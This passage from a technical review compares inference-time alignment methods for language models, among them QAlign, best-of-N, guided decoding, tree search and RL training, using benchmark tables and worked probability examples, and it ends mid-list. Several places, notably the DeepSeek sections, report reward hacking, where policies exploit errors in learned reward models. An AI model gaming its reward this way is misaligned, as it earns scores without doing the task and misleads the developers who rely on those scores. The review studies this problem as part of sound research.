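The second experiment used Tülu 3, a family of open models released with their training data and intermediate versions. The base model was Tülu3-8B-SFT, which had been trained on examples to follow instructions, and the reward model was Tülu3-8B-RM, from the same family. Faria and Smith also included Tülu3-8B-DPO for comparison. Its developers had trained the SFT version further on 271,000 pairs of responses with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

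The five benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH500 (500 problems from MATH), TruthfulQA (questions that can mislead a model into false answers), MMLU-Redux (questions on academic and general knowledge) and IFEval (prompts with precise instructions). Each method used 1,024 responses per prompt, and β was 0.5. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
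|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, SFT model | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Majority vote, SFT model | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| Weighted vote, SFT model | 53.0 | 85.2 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| QAlign, SFT model | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| Majority vote, DPO model | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

IFEval has no short final answers to vote on, so the response is chosen by minimum Bayes risk instead. Among the methods that use the SFT model, QAlign has the best result on every benchmark.

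QAlign's average is 1.5 points higher than that of the DPO model with voting, but the DPO model is ahead on three of the five benchmarks, by 0.1 to 0.8 points. Most of QAlign's lead comes from TruthfulQA. Without that benchmark, QAlign averages 70.9 and the DPO model 70.7. QAlign is therefore better described as roughly equal to the DPO model when both can use 1,024 responses per prompt.

That result is still notable for a method that changes no weights. But training happens only once, and Faria and Smith put it at about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ operations. By a rough estimate, QAlign uses as many operations on 3,500 prompts with 300-token responses. QAlign can also be run on the DPO model, but the experiment didn't include this.

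QAlign beats best-of-N by 13.6 points, but plain majority vote, which uses no reward model, beats best-of-N by 8.8. Because QAlign also votes, its 4.8-point lead over majority vote is the better measure of what the reward model and the chain add together.

The setting was also unfavourable to best-of-N, whose error rate had begun to rise well before 1,024 responses. A developer could have limited the damage by choosing a smaller N or by using a regularised version of best-of-N, which is designed to cope with errors in the reward model.

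QAlign and weighted voting should agree in the limit if they use the same β, so a gap between them means that at least one was still far from the limit. Weighted voting did especially badly on IFEval, perhaps because a few highly scored responses dominated the vote. On the other four benchmarks it averaged 61.6, compared with 59.7 for plain voting and 65.0 for QAlign. This suggests that QAlign's chain makes better use of the reward model than weighting independent draws does, at least with these 8-billion-parameter models from 2024.

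Faria and Smith set β so that the chain accepted about half of its proposed changes on 128 samples from the GSM8K training data, then used the same β on all five benchmarks. A 50% acceptance rate helps the chain keep moving, but it does not measure how far one can trust the reward model. The protection a fixed target gives depends on that trust being judged well, as the four responses show.

An acceptance rate of 50% may also imply quite mild optimisation. If rewards follow a bell curve and each proposal is a complete rewrite, that rate corresponds to a β of about 1.05σ, and the average reward under π is close to that of best-of-4. QAlign's proposals keep part of the old text, so its actual target may be more aggressive. Still, the comparison with best-of-4 suggests a simple baseline that Faria and Smith did not report. A system could split 1,024 independent responses into 256 groups of four,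 take the highest-scoring response from each group, and hold a vote among the winners. If this performed as well as QAlign, the chain would be unnecessary.

### Waiting for the chain

QAlign can't edit a response until it has decided whether to keep the previous edit, so the steps must run one after another. If writing and scoring half a response takes five seconds, a chain of 1,024 responses takes about 85 minutes. Best-of-N and ordinary voting avoid this wait because their draws are independent. Faria and colleagues timed QUEST on 2,000 texts with a single graphics processor. Running 128 steps per text took six hours, while generating 128 independent translations per text took one hour, even though QUEST generated about half as many tokens. Running several chains side by side helps, but each one needs time to move away from its starting point.

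A variant of the method avoids the wait by drawing all its responses independently and in parallel instead of making edits. It then goes through the responses in order and applies an acceptance rule to each. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) prove in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* that, for any number of draws, this gives a distribution at least as close to the target as picking one response in proportion to its weight, as soft best-of-n does. Their paper is about combining several trained policies, but the proof also covers reward-weighted targets.

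Proportional picking and the acceptance rule give different results even with two draws. Suppose one response has a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 1. Picking in proportion to weight returns the heavier one two thirds of the time. Under the acceptance rule, the system always moves from the lighter response to the heavier one, and moves the other way half of the time. Since either response is equally likely to come first, it returns the heavier one 75% of the time. Both methods give too little probability to high-weight responses when there are few draws, but the acceptance rule corrects this faster. Kurennoy and colleagues tested both methods on small artificial problems where they could calculate the exact distributions. Nine draws with the acceptance rule came closer to the target than nine with proportional picking in all five settings, and closer than 51 with proportional picking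 in three of them.

However, neither rule can return a response that the base model never produced. Kurennoy and colleagues show that for long responses the number of draws must grow roughly as exp(KL(target ‖ base model)), and that no rule for choosing among independent draws can avoid this. A target 10 nats from the base model would need around 22,000 draws. In their example, the divergence grows in proportion to response length, so the number of draws grows exponentially with length. QAlign's sequential edits could in principle avoid this limit, because each one builds on a response that already scores well.

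### Later work with other targets

No one seems to have published an independent replication of the QAlign experiments. Later studies use similar chains, but most change the target, the edits or both.

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) separates the effect of the chain from that of voting, which the Tülu experiment does not. It reports results for a Metropolis-Hastings sampler that uses no reward model. The sampler targets a sharpened version of the model's own distribution, which raises each response's probability to a power and so favours responses that are already likely. With Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500, an ordinary response was correct 47.7% of the time and a response from the chain 65.8%. With a vote over 16 responses, the figures were 62.5% and 71.1%, so voting cut the chain's advantage from 18 points to about 9. A version of the model trained on task rewards scored almost the same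 as the chain, with 65.8% for one response and 70.8% for a vote.

Comparisons with a small best-of-N are less favourable to MCMC chains. *REWIND* (2026) tests best-of-10 and a standard MCMC sampler that makes ten random revisions to each block of text. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, best-of-10 did better on three of five benchmarks: GSM8K (81.9% against 79.5%), MATH500 (73.0% against 72.6%) and the 2025 AIME exam (13.3% against 10.0%). MCMC did better on GPQA, by 3 points, and on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, by about 9.

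The method in *REWIND* adds a revision at a position chosen using the model's uncertainty instead of at random. This raised the MATH500 score from 72.6% to 77.6%, so random positions are probably a weakness of QUEST and QAlign too. Choosing positions differently would change their acceptance rule, though, because the simple length factor holds only when every position is equally likely to be chosen.

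Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) extend importance weighting in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*. They add random noise to the model's internal state just before it computes the next-token probabilities. After each batch of 32 responses, they shift the noise towards the values that led to high rewards, and they repeat this 32 times. This addresses the main weakness of weighted voting, which doesn't use earlier draws to improve later ones, but it requires access to the model's internals.

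The new method reached a higher average reward than best-of-1,024 in all 12 combinations of dataset, base model and reward model. GPT-4 preferred its responses in nine combinations, with two ties and one narrow loss. However, the method uses the mathematics of the reward-weighted distribution to maximise reward, returning the highest-scoring response it has found, so its results are not evidence that a fixed target is safe.

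*Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time* (Jiang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to models that answer questions about images. It also uses a sharpened version of the model's own distribution instead of a reward model. Three extra terms favour words that the image supports, text that the model is confident about, and responses that are neither too short nor repetitive. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 52.0% to 54.6%. The paper gives a full average for four models trained from the same base, and three of them scored lower than this.

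The improvement took 22 to 24 times as many tokens as a single response. A second version, which revises only the most recent part of the reasoning and follows outlines from similar solved problems, needed 15 to 18 times as many and reached 54.3%. The main results don't include a majority vote over about 20 ordinary responses, which would use a similar number of tokens, so it is unclear whether the chain was worth the extra computation.

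Jiang and colleagues also ran the sampler with different parts of the target switched off. Sharpening alone gave an average of 53.4%. Adding only the confidence term lowered the average to 51.3%, worse than the original model without any chain. They attribute this to confident mistakes, which the term rewards along with confident correct answers.

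## The case for searching over partial responses

In the earlier example of a 40-step solution where the model gets each step right 70% of the time, a fully correct solution takes about 1.6 million draws on average, because every draw starts from the beginning. If the system could instead check each step as soon as it appeared and redraw only the wrong ones, each step would take 1/0.7 draws on average, and the whole solution would take about 57 single-step draws. Searching over partial responses can therefore make it easy to build a long response that is far too rare to draw whole, provided that something can judge the unfinished parts.

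### The value of a partial response

The ideal judge is an exact value function. Rohatgi and colleagues use the version that averages the weights of the completed responses:

V(x, y₁…y_h) = average of exp(r(x, y)/β) when the base model completes y₁…y_h

The value of a complete response is its own weight, exp(r(x, y)/β), and the value of an empty response is Z. With an exact value function, a system could sample from π one step at a time, where a step is a token or a longer piece of text. It would multiply the base probability of each possible next step by the value of the resulting text:

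π(y_h | x, y₁…y_h₋₁) = p(y_h | x, y₁…y_h₋₁) · V(x, y₁…y_h) / V(x, y₁…y_h₋₁)

Dividing by the value before the step makes the probabilities add up to one, because that value is the average of the possible values after the step. The probability of a whole response is the product of its step probabilities. Each intermediate value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so these values cancel and leave p(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), which is π.

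To apply the rule to the earlier example with responses A, B and C (rewards 0, 1 and 2), suppose that A and C share an opening, B has a different one, and β = 1. The base model continues the shared opening to A 93% of the time and to C 7% of the time, which gives the opening a value of 1.43. B's opening has a value of 2.72. Reweighting by value lowers the probability of the shared opening from 75% to 61%, and then raises the probability of continuing it to C from 7% to 35%. C therefore appears 21% of the time, as it does under π.

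This guarantee holds for sampling, but not for always taking the highest-value step. In the example, a system that did so would begin with B's opening and never reach C, the best response. Rohatgi and colleagues show that even with an exact value function, algorithms designed to maximise reward can achieve less of it than algorithms designed to sample.

### Rejecting whole responses or single steps

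Rejection sampling can work on whole responses or on steps, and Rohatgi and colleagues compare the costs. For whole responses, the number of draws grows in proportion to the largest ratio of target to base probability over all responses:

C_seq = the largest value of π(y|x) / p(y|x)

For single steps, the system draws a next step from the base model, accepts or rejects it using the value function, and moves on once it has accepted one. The cost is roughly C_act × H, where H is the number of steps and C_act is the largest ratio for any one step:

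C_act = the largest value of π(y_h | x, y₁…y_h₋₁) / p(y_h | x, y₁…y_h₋₁)

C_act is never larger than C_seq, and it can be exponentially smaller. Suppose a response consists of 20 choices between 0 and 1, the base model makes each choice at random, and only one string is correct. The target gives that string a probability of 1 and the base model gives it 1/2²⁰, so C_seq is 2²⁰, and a system must draw about a million whole responses on average. At each step, however, the target gives the correct choice a probability of 1 and the base model gives it 1/2, so C_act is only 2. Searching step by step therefore takes an average of two draws per choice, or 40 in all. For a string of 40 choices, the system would need about a trillion whole responses or 80 single-step draws.

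Search has the largest advantage over sampling when the difficulty is spread over many steps. If 19 steps are easy and one depends on an insight that the model has once in a million tries, both methods need about a million draws. Search saves only the computation needed to rewrite the easy steps.

The example also assumes a judge that can tell from the first choice whether the string is still on track. A checker that recognises only the finished string can't guide the search in this way. Training a value function on completions from the base model would also be difficult, since 10,000 completions would have only about a 1% chance of including the correct string. Real tasks are usually easier, because an unfinished proof or essay contains signs of its quality that a model can learn to recognise from other prompts. Developers can then train the value function once and use it many times.

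### Scoring every token

The first widely cited methods for language models approximate this ideal in different ways. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, score the text after every token. At each position, their system takes the k most probable next tokens, adds each one to the text so far, and scores the results with an ordinary reward model:

score(token) = log p(token | x, text so far) + w · r(x, text so far + token)

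The system then picks the token with the highest score or samples among the k candidates. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) notes that sampling draws each token with a probability proportional to p · exp(w · r), which is the exact rule with exp(w · r) in place of the value function. The method therefore works to the extent that a reward model trained on complete responses also predicts how an unfinished one will turn out.

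With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, k = 10 and responses of up to 128 tokens, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. GPT-4 rated the ARGS response as good as or better than the greedy one on 64% of 300 prompts, but on only 54–55% when the comparison was with two common ways of sampling a single response. Raising w increased the reward up to a point and then lowered it, perhaps because a large w favours tokens that score well immediately.

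Khanov and colleagues compare ARGS mainly with other methods that generate a single response, not with best-of-N. In a later comparison by the developers of a rival method, ARGS took about as long as best-of-20 and achieved a slightly higher reward on one model and a clearly higher reward on another.

Token-level methods also have a practical limit. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that guiding a model during generation often requires access to its internals, which rules out many private models. A method that scores longer pieces of text only needs the model to be able to continue a partial response.

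### Learning a value function

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a separate model to score partial responses. They try two training methods. In the first, the base model writes complete responses, and the scorer learns to predict the final reward from each point in the response. In the second, the scorer learns to match the average of its own predictions after one more token, and at the end of the response it learns to match the true reward.

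Both versions estimate the average reward of the completions, not the average of exp(reward/β). The difference matters when β is small. In the example with A, B and C, the opening shared by A and C leads to an average reward of 0.13, because C is rare, while B's opening leads to a reward of 1. With β = 0.25, reweighting by average reward returns B about 91% of the time and C about 9%, whereas the reward-weighted distribution gives B 8% and C 91%. Mudgal and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal for an objective defined one token at a time, which they describe as more restrictive than the usual objective for whole responses.

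Controlled decoding can apply the scorer to each token or to blocks of tokens. In the blockwise form, the base model generates K continuations of M tokens each, the system keeps the one with the highest score, and the process repeats until the response ends. This amounts to applying best-of-K several times within one response. The system can show the user each chosen block immediately, whereas best-of-N must finish all N responses before it can show one.

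In the best-known experiment, the reward was the length of the response. Blockwise decoding with K = 6 reached about the same length and divergence from the base model as best-of-50. Six candidates can be enough because the selection is repeated for each block. Mudgal and colleagues apply the best-of-N bound on divergence to each block, so choosing among six candidates in three successive blocks allows a divergence of up to about 2.9 nats, the same as choosing once among 50.

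The results were weaker for human preferences than for length, which is an unusually easy reward for this purpose. When the goal was a helpful and harmless reply, token-level guidance helped little, while blockwise decoding helped substantially but did not match best-of-K. Blockwise decoding also fell short of best-of-K on summaries of Reddit posts. Given two complete replies, the learned scorers picked the preferred one only about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model they had learned from. Shorter blocks generally gave worse results, and the experiments stopped at blocks of 32 tokens because longer ones would lose the savings over best-of-K.

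### Choosing where a segment ends

A fixed block may stop in the middle of a phrase, where a reward model has little to judge. In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) end each segment where the base model becomes uncertain about the next token. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. Language models tend to be confident within a phrase or thought and less confident at the start of a new one, so these high-entropy points often mark natural breaks.

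Their method, CARDS, scores the response up to the end of each new segment with an ordinary reward model. It then accepts the segment with probability:

min(1, exp((r(x, text so far) − threshold)/β))

If the method rejects a segment, the base model writes another from the same point. The threshold starts slightly above the reward model's score for the prompt alone and rises towards a final target as the response grows. The developers measured the following results on a standard dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. "Minutes" is the time taken to generate 100 responses, and the last column is GPT-4's rating of their quality.

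| Base model | Method | Minutes | Reward | GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Best-of-20 | 234.7 | 7.65 | 5.80 |
| Llama-7B | ARGS | 238.7 | 7.85 | 5.82 |
| Llama-7B | CARDS | 75.8 | 8.30 | 6.28 |
| Mistral-7B | Best-of-20 | 236.7 | 7.61 | 7.45 |
| Mistral-7B | ARGS | 244.3 | 8.85 | 7.57 |
| Mistral-7B | CARDS | 48.4 | 12.49 | 7.65 |

CARDS saved time because it generated about 830 tokens for each final response with Llama-7B, compared with 2,560 for best-of-20. Both methods produced about 18 tokens per second, which suggests that best-of-20 generated its 20 responses one after another. It could have been much faster if it had generated them in parallel.

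The gains in quality are also smaller than the rewards suggest. With Mistral-7B, CARDS raised the reward from 7.61 to 12.49, but GPT-4's rating increased by only 0.2. The same reward model guided the search and scored the results, so the reward is a less independent measure than the rating.

### Growing and pruning a tree

CARDS works on one response at a time, whereas *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) keeps many partial responses and repeatedly prunes them. In its standard setting, the base model writes the first quarter of each of 128 responses. The system keeps the best 32, has the base model continue each of them in four ways, and repeats this until the responses are complete. A reward model then picks the final response. This requires generating as many tokens as best-of-128, but all the tokens after the first quarter continue promising partial responses.

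To score the unfinished responses, TreeBoN compares two policies: the base model and a version of it that developers have trained further with DPO. The exact step-by-step rule explains why this comparison is useful. Multiplying its first h factors gives:

log(π(y₁…y_h | x) / p(y₁…y_h | x)) = log V(x, y₁…y_h) − log Z(x)

If DPO training had reached π exactly, the log-ratio of the DPO policy to the base model would rank partial responses in the same order as the value function. TreeBoN uses this ratio but gives more weight to early tokens. The weighting made little difference, as the win rate over best-of-N was 62.1% with it and 61.5% without it. Using only the DPO policy's log-probabilities reduced the win rate to 21.7%.

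GPT-4 preferred TreeBoN's responses to those of best-of-128 about 60–65% of the time across four datasets, in three runs with 100 prompts per dataset. On one of these datasets, TreeBoN still won 55% of comparisons when it started with only eight partial responses, which took 6.3% of the computation.

TreeBoN's benefit depended heavily on the setting. On GSM8K, with a process reward model and a limit of 192 tokens, it solved 51.0% of the problems, compared with 43.7% for best-of-128. At 384 tokens, best-of-128 was slightly ahead, with 97.3% against 95.7%. With this scorer, TreeBoN helped only when the limit was too short for responses to finish their reasoning. But in a separate GSM8K experiment without the process reward model, it beat best-of-N by a 9% margin at a limit of 576 tokens.

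TreeBoN also needs a DPO-trained policy to guide the base model. A developer who already has such a policy could generate responses from it directly, so to justify the tree search, TreeBoN should outperform that policy as well as best-of-N sampling from the base model.

### Looking ahead before each token

Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in the Go program AlphaGo, explores several possible continuations before committing to a step. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) applies it to language models trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO trains a value model alongside the policy to predict, from a partial response, the reward the policy will eventually earn. Developers normally discard this value model after training, but Liu and colleagues use it to guide the search.

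To choose one token, their system runs a series of simulations, each with four stages:

1. Select: starting from the current text, follow the branches of the tree to a point that the search has not yet explored.
2. Expand: add the most probable next tokens at that point as new branches.
3. Evaluate: score the text up to that point with the value model, or with the actual reward if the response is complete.
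4. Back up: use the score to update the averages along the path that led there.

In the first stage, the system repeatedly takes the token a with the highest value of:

Q(s, a) + c · p(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the reward from adding token a to text s, and p(a|s) is the policy's probability for that token. N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, a) is the number of visits to the text after adding a. The second term shrinks as a branch receives more visits, so the system also tries less explored branches. After 50 simulations, it chooses the next token based on how often the search visited each option, then starts again for the following token.

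The standard version of the algorithm estimates long-term reward by continuing the text from each new point (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*). Liu and colleagues use the value model's prediction instead, which takes much less computation. Even so, they estimate that each simulation makes the search take about twice as long as ordinary generation, or 100 times as long with 50 simulations, before any savings from reusing parts of the tree.

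The search improved results most on a task in which the model had to continue a negative text in a positive way. It succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for ordinary sampling from the same PPO policy and 51.5% for best-of-50. It also did better than sampling from a policy with four times as much PPO training. On a second task, the search reduced the toxicity of the worst of 25 continuations by 34%, compared with 5% for best-of-20.

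The comparison with best-of-50 shows that search made much better use of the value model, but not that good whole responses were too rare. If ordinary samples succeed half of the time, most sets of 50 probably contain a success, so selection must often have failed to find one. The selection used the value model, not a reward model for complete text. On helpful and harmless conversations, where Liu and colleagues report no best-of-N result, search raised the average reward only from 1.72 to 1.75 and the win rate in human evaluation by only 5 points.

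### The assumption behind all five methods

ARGS, controlled decoding, CARDS, TreeBoN and value-guided tree search all depend on scoring partial responses well enough to choose between them. If the scores aren't good enough, search may discard the beginning of the best response, and small errors can accumulate over many steps.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether an ordinary reward model is good enough to score partial responses. Li and colleagues found a strong correlation between the reward at the end of their uncertainty-based segments and the reward of the full response. Qiu and colleagues tested responses longer than 128 tokens and found little correlation between the reward a third of the way through and the reward of the full response, even at natural breaks. When they used an ordinary reward model to prune TreeBoN's tree, TreeBoN did only very slightly better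 than best-of-N.

CARDS and TreeBoN each did better in experiments run by its own developers, and the two sets of experiments used different models and response lengths. In the CARDS experiments with Llama-7B, CARDS was faster than TreeBoN and had a higher reward, 8.30 against 7.89. In the TreeBoN experiments, with roughly equal numbers of tokens, TreeBoN beat best-of-16 in 63% of comparisons at a limit of 192 tokens and 55% at 384, while CARDS won only about half.

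Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the value model in their tree search with the reward model. On helpful and harmless conversations, this lowered the average reward to 1.70, slightly below the policy's 1.72 without any search. The tree also mattered, since the reward fell to 0.89 when they used the value model to choose each token without looking further ahead.

### Guided decoding in 2025 and 2026

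Most of these results used models from 2023 and 2024, and later work has shifted towards reasoning tasks and more efficient inference. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) uses a small model to draft text and a reward model to steer that text towards the reward-weighted distribution of a larger base model. On benchmarks including MATH500 and GSM8K, this method was more accurate than soft best-of-n with the small model. In some settings it was also more accurate than soft best-of-n with the large model, and it reduced total waiting time by up to 28%.

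Other recent results depend on the task and the policy. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) reports that rejecting individual tokens, with some backtracking, outperforms choosing the best of several blocks on text with strict formal constraints. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) compares token-level guidance with best-of-2 over successive rounds of DPO training. Guidance was clearly better with the original 3-billion-parameter model, but best-of-2 improved substantially with retraining.

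Some newer designs spend extra computation only on steps that look wrong. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026), the language model scores its own reasoning steps using a small trained add-on. If a step's score is high enough, the system keeps it. Otherwise, it tries again up to a fixed number of times, then takes the highest-scoring attempt.

A method can also combine search with selection among whole responses. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) builds N complete solutions independently, accepting each step with a probability that depends on a verifier's score for the step and an estimate of the value of the solution so far. It then takes a majority vote over the solutions' final answers.

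*When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a 2026 survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues, concludes that tree search works best when a system can reliably check the final result or accurately tell good partial solutions from bad ones. Mathematics and programming often meet this condition, since a program can check a numerical answer or run tests. The survey reports that methods based on Monte Carlo tree search routinely achieve gains of 10–40% over greedy decoding in these areas. Greedy decoding produces only one response, so these gains do not show that tree search is better than best-of-N.

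## The case for training the policy instead

Supporters of training would replace repeated selection or search with a one-time change to the model's weights, so that a single ordinary response is about as good as the one those methods would have found. The provider then generates only one response per prompt, which lowers its costs and shortens the user's wait.

### One approximation for all prompts

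Training maximises the objective J averaged over a large set of prompts, which is equivalent to minimising the policy's average divergence from the reward-weighted distribution π. Faria and Smith call the resulting policy a variational approximation. It is the closest to π on average among the policies the network can represent.

A low average divergence can include a severe failure on a single prompt. If the divergence is 0.1 on 99 prompts and 5 on the hundredth, the average is only 0.149. Removing that failure would lower the average about as much as reducing the divergence by 0.05 on each of the other prompts. Test-time methods avoid this compromise between prompts, but a trained policy can apply what it learns on one prompt to others.

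Developers can also correct the reward model's errors during training. Faria and Smith note that large alignment projects generally alternate between training the policy and collecting human preferences on its latest responses. The reward model is then trained on the kinds of text the policy now produces, which leaves the policy fewer errors to exploit.

Reinforcement learning (RL) moves the policy towards higher reward in many small steps. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the standard algorithm for reasoning tasks, the policy writes a group of responses to each question, and the algorithm compares each response with the rest:

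advantage of response i = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal, so the question contributes nothing to the update. RL therefore needs the base model to succeed occasionally, just as best-of-N does. But a policy that improves on easier questions may begin to solve harder ones later in training.

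*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through RL alone. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question, or about 5.3 million responses in all. Best-of-64 would generate about as many responses to answer 83,000 prompts. Training also takes compute for the weight updates, but the total does not grow with the number of prompts the model later answers.

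### Training best-of-N into the model

The output of best-of-N can itself be the target of training. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, begin with the probability that best-of-N returns a given response y. Let p(y) be its probability under the base model, and F(y) the probability that the base model draws a response with a lower reward. If no two responses have the same reward:

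P(best-of-N returns y) = (F(y) + p(y))ᴺ − F(y)ᴺ

The first term is the probability that no draw scores higher than y, and the second removes the cases where y never appears. With F = 0.95, p = 0.05 and N = 16, this gives the 56% stated earlier for the best of three responses.

Amini and colleagues train a policy q to minimise its KL divergence from this distribution. One way for best-of-N to return y is to draw it exactly once and draw lower-scoring responses the other N − 1 times, which has probability N · p(y) · F(y)ᴺ⁻¹. Counting only these cases gives a lower bound on the training objective, apart from a constant:

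(N − 1) · (average of log F(y) over responses from q) − KL(q ‖ p)

Dividing by N − 1 turns this into the objective J, with log F as the reward and β = 1/(N − 1). N therefore controls how far the policy can move from the base model, and a larger N does not require more samples during training. F depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses, so rescaling its scores without changing their order leaves the objective unchanged.

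Before training, the system draws responses from the base model, which it uses to estimate F by counting how many score lower than a given response. Amini and colleagues found that the estimates hardly changed after about 200 draws per prompt. Even 32 draws, which took ten minutes on one graphics processor, gave competitive results.

The first experiment trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews. Best-of-N gave the best trade-off between reward and divergence from the base model. The variational copy came closest. It produced half of the best trade-offs among the trained policies, and DPO, PPO and a fourth method produced the rest. The second experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with N = 100 and a larger reward model to evaluate the summaries. Best-of-N again had the highest win rates and rewards. The copy clearly beat PPO at low temperatures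 and roughly matched its win rate at higher ones.

On one sample post, the judge scored the untrained model's summary 3.08, PPO's 4.59, the copy's 6.79 and best-of-N's 9.18. The copy recovered a good part of best-of-N's benefit while generating one hundredth as much at test time. A simpler approach, training the model to imitate the winners of best-of-N, did not give a good trade-off between reward and divergence.

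### DeepSeek's attempts at search

Reasoning models provide stronger evidence for training. During RL, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with a single response per problem. The reward came from fixed rules that checked the final answer and the format, and ran test cases on code. DeepSeek didn't use a learned reward model for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit such models' errors in large-scale RL.

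DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did little to keep R1-Zero near its original base model. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward-weighted distribution at that β is nearly the base model's distribution restricted to correct responses.

One response from a model of this kind can contain several attempts at a problem. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, and the model increasingly checked its work and explored alternatives. R1, the finished model, averaged 8,793 tokens on competition problems from 2024, using fewer than 7,000 on simple ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in Nature, contrasts this with majority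 vote and tree search, which do not adjust their computation to a problem's difficulty in this way.

R1 solved 61.8% of these competition problems, compared with 24.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which used an average of 711 tokens. A majority vote over 16 GPT-4o responses used more tokens than R1 but barely improved on a single response. According to DeepSeek, this is because independent samples can't build on one another. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

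DeepSeek tried process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search before settling on RL with rule-based rewards. It gives three reasons for dropping process reward models:

- General reasoning has no obvious unit that counts as a step.
- Judging whether a step is correct is difficult. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned process reward model leads to reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores without doing the task well. Retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates the training process.

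DeepSeek also tried tree search, prompting the model to divide its answers into steps and using a value model to guide the search. It then trained both the policy and the value model on the results, hoping that each round would improve the next, as happened with AlphaGo. But text has far more possible continuations than a board game, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each branch, and the model sometimes got stuck on answers that were only locally good. The search also relied on the value model at every step, and an accurate one was difficult to train.

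*DeepSeek-R1* gives no scores for these attempts and cautions that they don't prove the methods can't produce good reasoning models. It says that process reward models are good at ranking complete responses and can assist guided search, and that tree search with a pretrained value model can improve results at test time. DeepSeek objected that using these methods in large-scale training was difficult and took too much computation, so its experience is only weak evidence against searching with a finished policy.

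RL did not meaningfully improve AIME results in DeepSeek's early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on the 2024 exam when trained with RL, and 72.6% when trained instead on data generated with R1, a stronger model. DeepSeek used learned reward models for general helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final RL stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Training against a learned reward model therefore carries the same risk as maximising its score at test time.

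### A target without a reward model

RL may mainly make a model choose answers it could already produce. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the Nature paper, explains that if the correct answer is among the base model's 15 most probable answers, training can make it the most probable one. If RL does little else, better sampling from the base model might achieve the same result without further training.

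Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, claim that such sampling nearly matches RL. Their target is the sharpened distribution mentioned earlier, known as the power distribution. For a power α greater than 1, it is:

p^α(y|x) = p(y|x)^α / (sum of p(y′|x)^α over all responses y′)

With α = 4, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The resulting distribution is reward-weighted, with the base model's own log-probability, log p(y|x), as the reward and β = 1/(α − 1).

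Sampling at low temperature differs from this. A temperature of 1/α raises each next-token probability to the power α and renormalises before drawing the token. An example adapted from Karan and Du, with four two-token strings and α = 2, shows the difference.

| String | Base model | Power distribution | Temperature 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ab | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| ba | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
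| bb | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

The base model starts with b 56% of the time, because two strings begin with b, each with probability 0.28. Low temperature squares the totals for each start, which gives 0.56² = 0.31 for b and 0.44² = 0.19 for a, so it favours b even more. The power distribution squares the probability of each string before adding them, which gives 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.16 for b and still 0.19 for a. It therefore makes ab, the most probable string, more likely than under the base model, while low temperature makes it less likely. Karan and Du argue that the power distribution helps with reasoning, where a plausible next step may lead only to improbable continuations.

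### How the power sampler works

Karan and Du use Metropolis-Hastings, as QAlign does, but build the response in blocks:

1. Write the next 192 tokens at temperature 1/4.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far.
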